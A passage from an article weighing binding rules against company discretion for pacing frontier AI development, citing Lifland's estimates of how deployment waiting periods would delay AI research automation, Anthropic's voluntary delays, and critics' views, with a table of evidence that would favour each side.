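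His group also modelled how much time each measure would gain. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very wide range, but they suggest that the rule would help, though the delay would be far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks safety requires. The rule also wouldn't bind developers in China, which is one reason he wants an international agreement.

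Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It will apply "as an experiment" to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that it would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The number of days is fixed, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and when the experiment ends.

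### What evidence would favour each side?

The best evidence for discretion is a company accepting a commercial disadvantage by delaying its work when no rule requires it, and Anthropic has done this. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the company's six-week training delay is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

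It is less clear how much these delays improved safety, or whether they were entirely voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic has made sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations compelled several of them. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei is describing the harm to Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland the benefit to everyone else, so a delay can set the company back considerably and still achieve little.

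Better evidence could come from several places:

| Question | Result that would favour binding rules | Result that would favour discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Do outside evaluators agree with companies about thresholds? | They often find crossings that companies missed or denied | They usually agree, even when the finding is expensive |
| What do companies do when safeguards fall short? | They go ahead and point to their rivals | They accept long delays without being forced to |
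| How do rivals respond to a pause? | They slow down too, or at least don't speed up | They speed up and take the pausing company's customers and staff |
| What do firm rules lead companies to do? | They build useful safeguards earlier | They spend heavily on safeguards that do little |

In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks probably isn't long enough to count. He would have much more reason to concede if Anthropic extended the delay in January because its safety work was unfinished, while a competitor released a stronger model. The six weeks will also give some indication of whether OpenAI and Google slow down, carry on as before or use the time to pull ahead.
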